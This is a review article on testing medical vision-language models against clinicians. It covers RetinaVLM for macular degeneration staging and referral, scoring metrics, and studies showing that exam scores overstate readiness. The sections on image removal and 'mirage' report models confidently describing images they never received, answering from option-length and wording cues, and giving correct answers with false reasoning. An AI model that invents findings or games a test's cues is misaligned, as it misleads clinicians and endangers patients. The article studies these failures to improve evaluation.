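# Testing medical vision-language models against junior clinicians on routine imaging tasks

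## The models, the tasks and the people they are compared with

A medical vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes a medical image and a written instruction and answers in text. It can name the stage of a disease, recommend how soon the patient should see a specialist, or draft the report for the patient's record. Hospital doctors below the rank of consultant do much of this work, so they are a natural comparison for the models. In *Specialized curricula for training vision language models in retinal image analysis*, Holland, Taylor and colleagues (2025) built a model, RetinaVLM, and compared it with ophthalmologists (doctors who specialize in the eye), opticians and several other models on one eye disease.

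### From picture to text

Most VLMs that write free text have three parts, which Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, set out in a compact form. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into an embedding, a long list of numbers that records what the network has picked up there. An adapter converts each of these lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted patches and the words of the question as one sequence and continues it, one word or word fragment at a time. For an image x and a question q, the probability of an answer a is

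p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

where E is the encoder, P the adapter, f the language model and emb(q) the question's own word embeddings. The language model never receives the picture itself. If a small lesion leaves no trace in E(x), it cannot affect the answer, and the model may still write a fluent one.

Lee and colleagues note that developers of most current VLMs train the encoder and the language model together on images and text. An earlier method freezes both, keeping their internal numbers fixed, and trains only the small adapter between them. This takes little computation and preserves the language model's abilities, but such models have scored lower, which researchers have attributed to the adapter's limited capacity. RetinaVLM uses the earlier method.

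VLMs also differ in the range of uses they are trained for. A foundation model learns from broad data and serves many uses. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that a foundation model is defined by its ability to apply what it has learned to other tasks, rather than by its size. A specialist model is trained further on data for one clinical field or disease. Each has a typical weakness. According to *ACE-LoRA* (2026), a paper on adapting medical VLMs, models that learn from one type of image usually fail on unfamiliar datasets without further training, while models that learn from many types struggle with the fine detail of any one.

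### Three routine tasks and one disease

Disease staging means assigning an image or a patient to one of a fixed set of stages. Referral means deciding whether and how soon a patient should see a specialist. Report writing is the least constrained of the three tasks because a report has no single correct wording, whereas a stage or referral level is a short answer that researchers can check against a key. In radiology, according to *Clinical AI in Radiology*, the writer has to find what matters in the image, judge its significance and explain it to the doctor who requested the scan, and reports vary in style and completeness.

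Holland and colleagues studied age-related macular degeneration (AMD), a set of ageing changes in the macula, the central part of the retina that people use for reading and recognizing faces. The British guideline on AMD is *Age-related macular degeneration* (2018), from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for the health service. In the "wet" form, new blood vessels grow in the macula, and clinicians can inject drugs into the eye to block this growth, which can help while the disease is active. The "dry" form involves no new vessels. According to figures quoted by NICE, late AMD affects about 2.4% of people in the UK aged 50 or over and 12.2% of those aged 80 or over.

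Clinics look for wet AMD with optical coherence tomography (OCT). The scanner sends light into the eye and measures the reflections from different depths, much as ultrasound does with sound, to build a cross-section of the retina's layers. A full scan is a stack of these cross-sections, and RetinaVLM takes one at a time as input.

Several signs on these slices mark the stages. Drusen are deposits beneath the retina. Hypertransmission is a bright band in the deeper tissue, which appears where the pigment layer above has wasted away and lets the scanner's light through. Subretinal hyperreflective material is bright matter under the retina. Fluid may also collect within or beneath the retina. Holland and colleagues' ophthalmologists used six stages. The last column of the table gives the closest NICE category for each.

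| Stage in the study | Sign on the scan | Closest NICE category |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | No small drusen | Normal eyes |
| Early | Small drusen | Normal eyes |
| Intermediate | Medium to large drusen | Early AMD |
| Late dry | Wasting of the pigment layer, visible as hypertransmission | Late AMD (dry) |
| Late wet (inactive) | Subretinal hyperreflective material or other scarring | Late AMD (wet inactive) |
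| Late wet (active) | Any fluid within or under the retina | Usually late AMD (wet active) |

The two systems differ at both ends of the scale. NICE counts an eye with only small drusen as normal and has no intermediate stage. At the other end, the study treats any fluid as active wet disease, whereas NICE classes persistent fluid that has not responded to treatment as inactive disease and has a separate "indeterminate" category for fluid without new vessels. One slice cannot show whether earlier injections worked, so a scheme based only on images has to simplify here. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that grading systems for AMD disagree, that the signs of different stages overlap and that ophthalmologists often make intuitive judgments beyond the strict criteria. The "correct stage" in this study is therefore the one its own rules assign.

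### Who sees the patient

In the UK the first person to suspect AMD is often an optometrist, who tests eyesight, examines the eye for disease and refers patients onward. Dispensing opticians supply glasses and other vision aids. People often call both "opticians", and Holland and colleagues use that word for the practitioners who sent most of the study's referral patients to hospital. According to *The optical professions and how they are regulated*, by the Association of Optometrists (AOP), the UK has about 16,000 optometrists, most of them in high-street practices, and roughly 2,700 ophthalmologists, most of them in hospitals.

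For suspected active wet AMD, NICE asks for an urgent referral to a macula service, normally within one working day, and for treatment within 14 days of referral. It advises against referring people with early AMD and no symptoms, and it limits referral for late dry AMD to a few specific reasons. Some areas filter suspected wet AMD in primary care before patients reach the hospital. *Maculopathy Referral Filtering & Monitoring* (2020), from LOCSU, the support unit for local optical committees, describes such a service. The filtering is done because non-specialists tend to over-diagnose wet AMD, as Holland and colleagues write, and every needless urgent referral takes up clinic time that treatable patients need.

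Holland and colleagues' referral task has three levels: referral within two weeks for patients with any sign of new vessel growth, within 18 weeks for patients at risk of active wet AMD who do not yet need treatment, and no referral for healthy eyes. The middle level reflects the protocol of one clinic, the Southampton Eye Unit, and includes patients with medium or large drusen, whom NICE would not refer to hospital if they had no symptoms.

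At the hospital the patient may see a trainee or a consultant. Specialist training in ophthalmology takes seven years (Royal College of Ophthalmologists, *New ophthalmology specialist training curriculum launched*, 2024). Doctors who complete it can join the national Specialist Register, practise without supervision and apply for consultant posts. Doctors below that level were called "junior doctors" until September 2024, when their title changed to "resident doctors" (BMA, *"Junior" doctors change name to "resident" doctors*, 2024). The BMA, the doctors' trade union, considered the old title misleading because these doctors are fully qualified and many have more than a decade of experience.

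Research papers still use the term "junior", but its meaning varies between studies. *Specialized Curricula for Training Vision-Language Models in Retinal Image Analysis*, a 2024 preprint by Holland and colleagues, defines it in the supplement as any ophthalmologist who is not a consultant. The study's six juniors had worked in eye clinics for between 2 and 15 years, so the label covers both a doctor near the start of training and one with twice as many years in eye clinics as the UK training programme lasts. The juniors and consultants all came from leading hospitals in the UK and Austria.

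### How RetinaVLM learned its trade

Foundation models had done well on medical licensing questions, but nobody had chosen their training data with a particular clinical job in mind. So Holland and colleagues asked ophthalmologists to list the skills needed to manage AMD from scans, and built training material to teach those skills.

RetinaVLM's encoder is a ResNet50, a convolutional network (one that passes small filters over the image) with about 23 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. The team trained it on 41,926 unlabelled OCT slices to produce matching embeddings for differently altered copies of the same image. The language model is Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and is openly available from Meta. A linear adapter connects the two. It is a single table of 2,048 by 4,096 numbers, or a little over 8 million. The encoder and the language model stay frozen while the adapter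 is trained.

The software first halves the resolution of each slice, so that one pixel covers about 7 micrometres of depth and 23 of width, and crops it to 192 by 192 pixels. Some signs of AMD are bright specks as small as 30 micrometres, or about four pixels by one at this scale. The encoder then condenses the slice into 36 embeddings, which replace a marker in the instruction text.

Training had two parts. In the first, the team used a program to sort 41,926 slices into 40 clusters of similar images. Senior ophthalmologists looked at 20 images from each cluster, and where most of them shared a feature, such as large drusen, they gave that label to the whole cluster. They had to inspect only about 800 images this way, but a slice could get a label that did not fit it. The team combined these labels with the patient's age, sex and eyesight score in a short table for each image. A separate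 language model, WizardLLM-70B, then wrote about ten questions and answers per table without access to the image. Training on the resulting 408,545 pairs produced an interim model, RetinaVLM-Base.

The second part used 330 of the same images. Two junior ophthalmologists, with 3 and 10 years of experience, wrote one full report per image between them, and the less experienced one wrote 244 of the reports. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned the text of these reports into 71,165 question-answer pairs, about 216 per image, on topics that included the reasoning behind a stage, the urgency of referral and report writing itself. The questions were varied to keep the model from memorizing the answers, which it could have done with only a few questions per image. Each part of the training ran for 100,000 steps of 12 examples, so each of the 330 images was used about 3,600 times. The finished model is RetinaVLM-Specialist.

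Holland and colleagues compared RetinaVLM-Specialist with three other VLMs and an image encoder. Med-Flamingo and LLaVA-Med are medical foundation models adapted from general VLMs with text and images from biomedical publications and, for Med-Flamingo, textbooks. The third VLM was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. GPT-4o also wrote RetinaVLM-Specialist's advanced exercises. The image encoder, RETFound, can assign an image to a category but cannot write text.

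All of these models, and the Llama 3 inside RetinaVLM, date from 2024 or earlier, although the journal article appeared in August 2025. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) lists newer medical VLMs, including MedGemma, which joins a language model to a medical image encoder, and Lingshu and Fleming, which build on newer general-purpose VLMs.

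### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose that 100 people have a scan and 20 of them need urgent treatment. An invented model flags 24 people as urgent.

| | Needs urgent treatment | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags as urgent | 16 (true positives) | 8 (false positives) |
| Model does not flag | 4 (false negatives) | 72 (true negatives) |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model finds, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone, 72 of 80, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of its urgent calls that are right, 16 of 24, or 67%. The false discovery rate is the remainder, the 8 wrong calls among 24, or 33%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, a kind of average that stays low if either of the two is low. From the counts it is

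F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 32 / (32 + 8 + 4) = 0.73

where TP, FP and FN stand for true positives, false positives and false negatives. True negatives do not enter into it.

The case mix, meaning the proportions of healthy, mild and severe cases among the people tested, changes some of these figures but not others. Suppose the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, screens 1,000 people, of whom 20 need treatment. It still finds 16 of them, but it now also flags 98 people who do not need treatment. The false discovery rate rises to 86% and F1 falls to 0.24. An F1 score from one group of patients therefore does not carry over to a group with a different case mix.

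Staging has six possible answers, and Holland and colleagues scored it with micro F1, which adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives across all stages before applying the F1 formula. A wrong stage counts as both a false positive for the stage the model named and a false negative for the true one. If a model stages 6 of 10 images correctly and 4 wrongly, its score is 12 / (12 + 4 + 4) = 0.60, the same as its accuracy. The score can exceed accuracy when a model fails to name any stage, because the study counted such an answer only as a false negative. If 2 of the 4 failures are of that kind, the score rises to 12 / (12 + 2 + 4) = 0.67, although accuracy is still 0.60.

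## Why examination scores can overstate clinical readiness

Much of the evidence about the medical ability of VLMs comes from examination questions and journal quizzes, and much less from tasks such as staging and referral. *KorMedMCQA-V* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical question from the Korean medical licensing examination. A 67-year-old man has had a sudden, severe headache for six hours, with a stiff neck, dizziness and vomiting. His blood pressure is 183/84. The candidate sees a CT scan of his brain and picks one of five diagnoses, all kinds of bleeding inside the skull. Before the candidate looks at the scan, the examiner has picked out the relevant image, summarized the history, excluded every cause other than bleeding and guaranteed that one of the five answers is right.

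Clinicians who read scans get much less help than an exam question provides. Many of the images are normal, the history may be missing, and there is no list of options certain to include the diagnosis. The Korean question still requires medical knowledge, but a model can answer it correctly without reading the scan, by using the history, recalling the question from its training data or ruling out options that look wrong. Even when it picks the right option, the reasons it gives may be false. Researchers can test for each of these problems.

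### Taking the image away

The most direct check is to remove the image and ask the same question again. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research did this with six models as the first of six stress tests. On 743 questions from the image quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. On 1,141 questions from a similar quiz in *JAMA*, it scored 86.6% with the images and 82.9% without them, a drop of less than four points.

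The team also asked board-certified clinicians to rate several sets of test questions on ten scales, such as the number of reasoning steps and the amount of visual detail a question requires. The clinicians judged the JAMA questions hard but mostly solvable from the text. They judged the NEJM questions demanding in both reasoning and visual detail. Developers often report scores on such sets side by side, as if the sets measured the same ability.

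For the next test, Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. Many had little text beyond a request for the diagnosis. Each had five options, so random guessing would score 20%. The table gives percent accuracy on these questions. Its last three columns come from later tests in which the team altered the options.

| Model | Image and text | Text only | Text only, options reordered | Text only, all wrong options replaced | Image and text, all wrong options replaced |
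|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 37.7 | 32.0 | 20.0 | 90.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 37.1 | 33.1 | 17.1 | 92.6 |
| o3 | 61.7 | 37.7 | 31.4 | 20.0 | 89.1 |
| o4-mini | 58.9 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 17.1 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 84.0 |

Four of the five models scored well above chance on questions that doctors considered unanswerable. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to choose an answer. A hospital would want a system to refuse when its image is missing, but the marking counted every refusal as an error.

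Open models also answer many medical image questions correctly without the image. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 configurations of open models on 7,706 questions from six sets of medical image questions. Average accuracy was 62.6% with the full question and 54.0% without the image.

### Describing pictures that nobody supplied

A model that answers without an image often gives no sign that the image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use the word "mirage" for cases in which a model describes an image it never received and reasons from it. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other 2025 models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no image attached. On average, the models confidently described nonexistent details more than 60% of the time. When the prompt included extra instructions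 that evaluators commonly add, most models did so for 90% to 100% of the questions.

The team asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of image, including an electrocardiogram and a photograph of skin, without supplying any image. Overall, diseases outnumbered normal results and refusals, and heart attack and melanoma were among the most common answers. In a clinic, a failed upload could therefore lead to an urgent referral based on an image the model never received.

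Asadi and colleagues found that four models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six sets of test questions when the images were removed, and that the medical sets were the easiest to answer without them. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. They infer that a model answering as if it had the image uses patterns in the questions that it does not use when told to guess. If so, asking a model to guess will underestimate how much of a test it can pass without the images.

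*Mirage* proposes deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. This filter left 514 of the 2,000 expert-level medical questions in MedXpertQA-MM. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 77.8% on the full set to 52.3% on the remainder, and GPT-5.1's from 65.5% to 41.1%. The filter also discards questions that a model got right by luck, which makes the remainder harder than a fair sample of image questions. Asadi and colleagues advise using it only to rank the models used in the filtering, and they do not claim that models never use images.

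*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces the habit to the way developers train these systems. Training shows the model an image V, a question Q and an answer A, and penalizes it for giving A a low probability. With both inputs, the lowest average penalty is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who has the question and the image. A model that ignores the image can still get down to H(A | Q). The difference is the information that the image adds to the question:

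H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

When the answers are predictable, reading the image can reduce a model's average training penalty only slightly. Suppose that 95% of the training questions about an enlarged heart have the answer "yes". A model that always gives "yes" a probability of 95% has an average penalty of 0.29 bits, so reading the X-ray perfectly could reduce the penalty by at most that much, compared with a full bit if the answers were evenly split. Training sets also contain no questions with the image missing, so the model gets no examples of declining to answer. In the same paper's tests, adding the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points across ten domains.

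Later training can make a model rely even less on the image. Developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model whenever its final answer matches the key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that such training improved accuracy on medical image questions but lowered a measure of how much the answers depended on the image from 48.2% to 39.8%. On some questions that need the image, a model that had this training on text alone did better with mismatched images than with the right ones.

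### Swapping the image for another

To test whether a model relied on the image when it answered a question correctly, researchers keep the question the same and change the image. Deleting the image shows only what the model does without one.

Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each picture with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They conclude that the models had learned pairs of pictures and answers, but acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder to read. An accuracy of about half is still well above the 20% expected from guessing, so the models must have used the new picture in many cases.

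In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight open systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For questions about whether a finding was present, they swapped in another patient's X-ray, once using an X-ray with the same correct answer and once using one with the opposite answer. A perfect reader would keep every correct answer after the same-answer swap and change every one after the opposite-answer swap. Qwen3-VL-32B, a general-purpose model, changed 25.7% of its correct answers after the same-answer swap and 48.4% after the opposite-answer swap. The 22.7-point difference reflects how much its answers depended on the finding itself, and would be 100 points for a perfect reader.

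LLaVA-Med, one of the models that Holland and colleagues compared with RetinaVLM, answered "yes" to every question whatever the X-ray showed. It scored 47.9% overall, while a medical language model that received no images scored 55.3%. On one block of questions, in which every finding was present, that text-only model scored 91.8%, and always answering "yes" would have scored 100%.

Lotfinia and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure. On questions that require the image, the best VLM scored 63.4% and the text-only model scored 53.0%. In a reader study with 200 balanced cases, two radiologists answered 86% and 82% correctly, while the systems answered between 50% and 73%.

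Some models did detect that the X-ray was missing. Gemma-4-26B, the best of the VLMs, declined every question about a finding when it had no X-ray. It usually replied, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest," when the team sent a photograph of a cat instead.

### Radiology board questions with and without images

Hirano, Miki and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, tested eight models on 233 image questions from three years of the examination that certifies Japanese radiologists, with and without the images. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score with images, 72%, and scored 67% without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70% with images and 59% without. The gain from images was statistically significant only for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5, according to McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that a model got right in one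 condition and wrong in the other.

In the text-only condition, the prompt told the models that they would receive no images. *Mirage* suggests that such a warning lowers scores, so o3's 67% may understate how well it could answer from the text alone.

Even questions designed to resist guessing can sometimes be answered without the image. *NeuroQA* (2026), a set of questions about brain MRI scans, balances its "yes" and "no" answers and excludes question templates that nearly always had the same answer. The best method that used no images still scored 49.4%, against 39.5% for random choice. Clinicians who answered 100 of the questions averaged 48.9%. A model could match them without looking at a scan, so a tie with these clinicians would not show that it can read one.

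### Questions the model may have met before

Language models learn from large amounts of web text, which can include examination papers and their answers. VQA-RAD, a widely used set of radiology questions, draws its cases from a free online database. Asadi and colleagues report that simply naming the test set in the prompt raised the models' accuracy, which suggests that the models had learned something about it in training.

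Rewriting examination questions is one way to detect contamination, where a model has already seen the questions in training. In *Performance Comparison of Cutting-Edge Large Language Models on the ACR In-Training Examination*, Young, Paloka and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 106 published questions from the American College of Radiology (ACR) examination for trainees. GPT-o1 scored 71.7%, GPT-4o 69.8% and GPT-o3 68.9%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34.9%. The team then rewrote 63 of the image questions to require new reasoning about the same image. Accuracy was 56.1% on the originals and 49.2% on the new versions. The difference was not statistically significant, and the team concluded that contamination may have played only a limited role.

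That conclusion is too strong for the data. When a single model answers 63 questions, chance can move its score by about 12 points in either direction, so the test could easily miss a real loss of seven points. Because the images stayed the same, the test would also miss a model that recognized a published image and remembered its diagnosis.

Restricting access to examination papers reduces the risk that their questions leaked into a model's training data, but does not remove it. Only members of the Japan Radiological Society can download the papers that Hirano and colleagues used, but some of the examinations took place before the models' training data ended, and the researchers could not rule out a leak.

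A model can also learn patterns in how a test is written without having seen the test questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a very large set about chest X-rays, with the images removed. The model learned which answers tend to follow which wordings, and on held-out questions it beat every leading VLM they compared and exceeded the average radiologist by more than 10%.

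The highest examination scores so far come from Choi and colleagues, who gave 51 VLMs 1,534 image questions from the Korean licensing examination. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash both scored 96.9% and GPT-5 scored 93.9%, while always choosing the most common answer letter would score 22.4%. The questions date from 2012 to 2023, and they reported no run without the images. The 96.9% may therefore reflect any mix of medical knowledge, recall of the questions and image reading.

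### Help from the answer options

Researchers who study examinations have long warned that a correct option that is longer or more specific than the others helps candidates who do not know the material. Wang and colleagues tested whether models benefit from the same flaw. They took 306 questions in which the right answer stood out by its length, had a language model edit the options to remove the difference, and ran both versions 20 times on each of 17 model configurations. Average accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. The models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited ones 2.9 points less often, which suggests that length had influenced their choices. Accuracy also fell by 3.5 points when the researchers reworded wrong options that absolute terms such as "always" or "never" had made implausible, and by 4.8 points when they removed telltale references to location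 or direction. Given only the options, without the question or image, open models averaged 29.7%.

Gu and colleagues shuffled the answer options of their 175 questions, which should make no difference to anyone who knows the answer. Shuffling lowered GPT-5's score by almost six percentage points when it answered without the image. It raised the score by between four and five points when the model had the image, so the loss appeared only when the model was guessing. Each difference amounts to 10 questions or fewer, and chance may explain part of it.

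Replacing the wrong options had a much larger effect. The team substituted answers from unrelated questions, one at a time, until all four had been replaced. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20%, the chance rate. The original combination of options had evidently been a clue, perhaps because the model had seen similar combinations in training. With the image, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9% for GPT-5 and from 46.3% to 84.0% for GPT-4o, although the images and correct answers had not changed. How well GPT-4o appeared to read the images therefore depended on how plausible the wrong answers were.

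The researchers also replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", which a cautious model should choose when it has no image. Four of the five models instead picked the right diagnosis more often than before, apparently because they had one fewer plausible answer to eliminate.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

Ordinary marking gives full credit for a correct multiple-choice answer, regardless of the explanation. Young and colleagues also calculated a "logic-adjusted" score that accounts for the model's clinical reasoning. GPT-o1 fell from 71.7% to 60.4%, losing credit for 12 of its 76 correct answers, and Grok 2.0 fell from 52.8% to 34.0%. Lotfinia and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-4V, an older model, in which more than a third of the correct answers to clinical image quizzes had flawed rationales, most often because the model misunderstood the image.

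For their last stress test, Gu and colleagues read the models' explanations. They found that some correct answers were based on features that were not in the image, and that step-by-step reasoning sometimes made an initial misreading worse. When asked to reason step by step, every model except o4-mini was less accurate on a sample of about 100 questions.

Hirano and colleagues had two radiologists, with 2 and 18 years of experience, grade the quality of four models' explanations on a five-point scale. The radiologists scored answers to the 92 questions from 2024 without knowing which model had written them, and they agreed closely. Their median scores were 4 and 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4 and 4.5 for o3, 3 and 3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 2 and 2 for GPT-4 Turbo. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked above o3 for explanation quality although it had answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

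In one case, a man in his thirties had briefly lost the ability to speak normally. GPT-4 Turbo placed the tumour in the wrong part of the brain. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro detected small calcifications in the tumour and little uptake of contrast dye, which led them to the right diagnosis.

Graders who score explanations can accept an invented finding if they read only the text. In *Mirage*, descriptions that models wrote without an image looked no different from those they wrote with one. Someone has to compare the explanation with the image, as the Japanese radiologists could.

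### The British radiology examination as a test case

Trainee radiologists in the UK have to pass the examination for Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists (FRCR). Until 2025 it included a rapid reporting paper, in which candidates had 35 minutes to judge 30 X-rays, about half of them normal, and needed 27 correct answers to pass.

Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, gave ten mock exams to a commercial system called Smarturgences and to 26 radiologists who had passed the real exam within the previous year. Smarturgences was not a VLM. Its developer, Milvue, had trained it on more than 600,000 X-rays to detect seven kinds of abnormality, and it could not interpret some body parts, such as the skull and the spine.

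The system's result depended on how the researchers marked the X-rays it could not interpret. When they left those X-rays out, it was right on 79.5% of the rest and passed two of the ten exam papers. When they counted each as "normal", it passed one. When they marked them all wrong, as an examiner would mark a blank, it passed none.

The radiologists averaged 84.8% on the X-rays that the system could read, and the average radiologist passed only four of the ten papers. The mock papers were probably harder than the real ones, but chance also affects the results. If all the images are equally hard, a reader who is right 85% of the time has about a one in three chance of getting at least 27 out of 30 correct. At 80% accuracy, the chance is about one in eight. A single pass or fail on such a paper is therefore weak evidence of a reader's accuracy.

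In 2025 the college replaced rapid reporting with a Short Case paper, in which candidates describe 25 X-rays, all of them abnormal. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tests a model on this format and was published by the model's developer, Harrison.ai, which sells radiology software. The company built 16 mock papers, each worth 125 marks, and estimated a pass mark for each, at an average of 73.2. A language model marked the answers. Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed 8 of the 16 papers. An extended version that can consult the company's other models passed 10. Its median score was 86.5, but its mean was 74.8 because it did badly on some papers. The general-purpose models GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 passed none.

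Those rivals' settings make the comparison lopsided. The company ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off and limited Claude Opus 4.7 to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, per answer, while its own model was allowed up to 300 tokens. Gemini 3 Flash is the lighter of the two Gemini 3.0 models in the Korean study. The pass mark, however, was stricter than necessary, since the company's own radiologists would have set it at about 50% of the marks.

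The Short Case format favours systems that report too much, because it has no normal images on which a false alarm could lose marks. On 70 mock papers in the old rapid format, where half the X-rays were normal, Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed 24.3% and the extended version passed 15.7%. Mall and colleagues attribute the lower pass rate to the extended version's tendency to write detailed descriptions, which lost it marks on normal images.

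The same report shows how much the answer format can affect a score. GPT-5.4 chose the correct diagnosis on 77.6% of 13,390 multiple-choice questions about X-rays, but its median score was 44 out of 125 when it had to describe the Short Cases in its own words. Only part of this gap comes from the missing answer options, because the cases, the marking and the demands on the model also differed.

### What examination results are good for

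Examinations are a quick and easy way to screen out weak models. Anyone can run one on a new model in an afternoon, repeat it on the next version and compare the result with a pass mark that people also have to meet. Choi and colleagues applied the official Korean pass rule, at least 40% in each session and 60% overall, to a mixture of text and image questions. Only 15 of the 51 models passed the 2022 paper, and 20 passed the 2023 paper.

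Image scores have also risen, including on tests that make guessing difficult. GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4o on the 175 NEJM questions that require the picture. On the Japanese radiology questions, the best score rose from 42% for GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, to 72% for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Ito, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language model performance on the Japanese Nuclear Medicine Board Examination*, found that text scores were improving faster than image scores. The best of their eight models, ChatGPT o1 pro, answered 89.5% of the text questions correctly and 66.0% of those with images. Comparing their results with earlier studies of the same examination, they estimated that scores had risen over about a year by roughly 20 points for text and 5 to 10 for images, although those studies used exam papers from different years.

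Reaching the human pass mark is weaker evidence of clinical readiness for a model than for a doctor. A candidate for the Japanese radiology board has trained in radiology for at least five years, and supervisors have watched them handle normal scans, poor images and unexpected findings. The examination tests a sample of the abilities they used in training. A model has no such supervised record, so its score is evidence only of how well it answers the kinds of questions on the examination.

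A pass therefore justifies testing a model on clinical images, provided that it scores well above what it achieves without images. Gu and colleagues recommend publishing such stress tests next to every accuracy figure, along with a description of how much reasoning and image reading each question set requires. A pass does not permit clinical use, and Harrison.ai states that its model is not cleared for this in any jurisdiction. A pass also cannot predict how many healthy patients a model would send to hospital. That number depends on the case mix, and measuring it requires images that were not chosen for being interesting, such as those in tests built from patient records.

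## Turning routine imaging work into a test

Researchers turn a clinic's routine work into a test by picking one decision, sampling patients, choosing what to show the model, writing an instruction and converting the reply into an answer they can score. Each choice can make the test easier or harder than the clinical work. Holland and colleagues describe their choices in enough detail to follow step by step.

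### Choosing the decision

Holland and colleagues built separate tests for staging and referral. A model names one of the six stages of AMD in the first and chooses one of the three levels of urgency in the second. In a further test on 396 images, it marks whether each of ten signs, such as fluid or drusen, is visible.

The referral answer is closer to patient care than the stage is, because a clinic could book an appointment from it. Some staging errors also matter much more than others. Mistaking small drusen for a healthy eye would change nothing under the NICE guideline, which counts both as normal, but mistaking active wet disease for inactive disease could delay an injection. The staging score counts the two errors equally. The referral score covers only the urgent level, so a model's score doesn't drop if it sends every healthy patient to a routine appointment.

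The staging instruction also asks for "the patient's most advanced AMD stage", although the model sees only one slice from one eye. The other eye, or another slice of the same eye, may show worse disease. The test measures how well a model reads a single image, and a clinic would still have to combine several readings to judge the patient's stage.

Other teams have tested different decisions. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) introduces RadM-Bench, a set of 720 radiology cases for which a model lists five possible diagnoses, with the most likely first. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, collected 32 patient cases, mostly of bone and joint problems, and asked for a diagnosis or a treatment plan. Qin, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *LMOD*, asked only narrow questions about eye images, such as whether an eye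 has glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve.

Broad answers take more human work to score than a stage, which Holland and colleagues could find in a reply with a text search. For RadM-Bench, two radiologists gave each diagnosis one point for the right class of disease, two for also naming the site or the cause, and three for naming both. The team multiplied the points by a weight that falls from 1.0 for the first diagnosis on the list to 0.2 for the fifth, and kept the highest score. A complete diagnosis in third place scores 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. For ClinEdge, one surgeon graded all 224 answers and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed every grade.

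### Choosing the patients

RetinaVLM's staging images come from an archive of 3,468 patients scanned at the Southampton Eye Unit between 2012 and 2020. Holland and colleagues set aside 396 images from 224 of these patients for testing. No patient appears in both the training and the test images, since a model could otherwise recognize an eye from its training. Ophthalmologists assigned a stage to 276 of the test images. Some patients contributed more than one image, so the set carries less information than images from 276 different people would.

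The referral set consists of 95 patients who came to the same hospital with suspected wet AMD between February and December 2023. Opticians had referred most of them, and none had yet received treatment for the condition.

| Test | Correct answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging | Healthy | 36 | 13% |
| Staging | Early | 18 | 7% |
| Staging | Intermediate | 64 | 23% |
| Staging | Late dry | 25 | 9% |
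| Staging | Late wet (inactive) | 75 | 27% |
| Staging | Late wet (active) | 58 | 21% |
| Referral | No referral | 25 | 26% |
| Referral | Within 18 weeks | 41 | 43% |
| Referral | Within two weeks | 29 | 31% |

Almost half of the staging images show late wet AMD, whereas late AMD of any kind is uncommon among people in the UK aged 50 or over. This mix suits a hospital that follows treated patients for years, but it would give a misleading picture of how the model would perform at a high-street optician's. Results for the rarer stages are also imprecise. For example, there are only 18 early-stage images, so each one changes the model's success rate for that stage by almost six percentage points.

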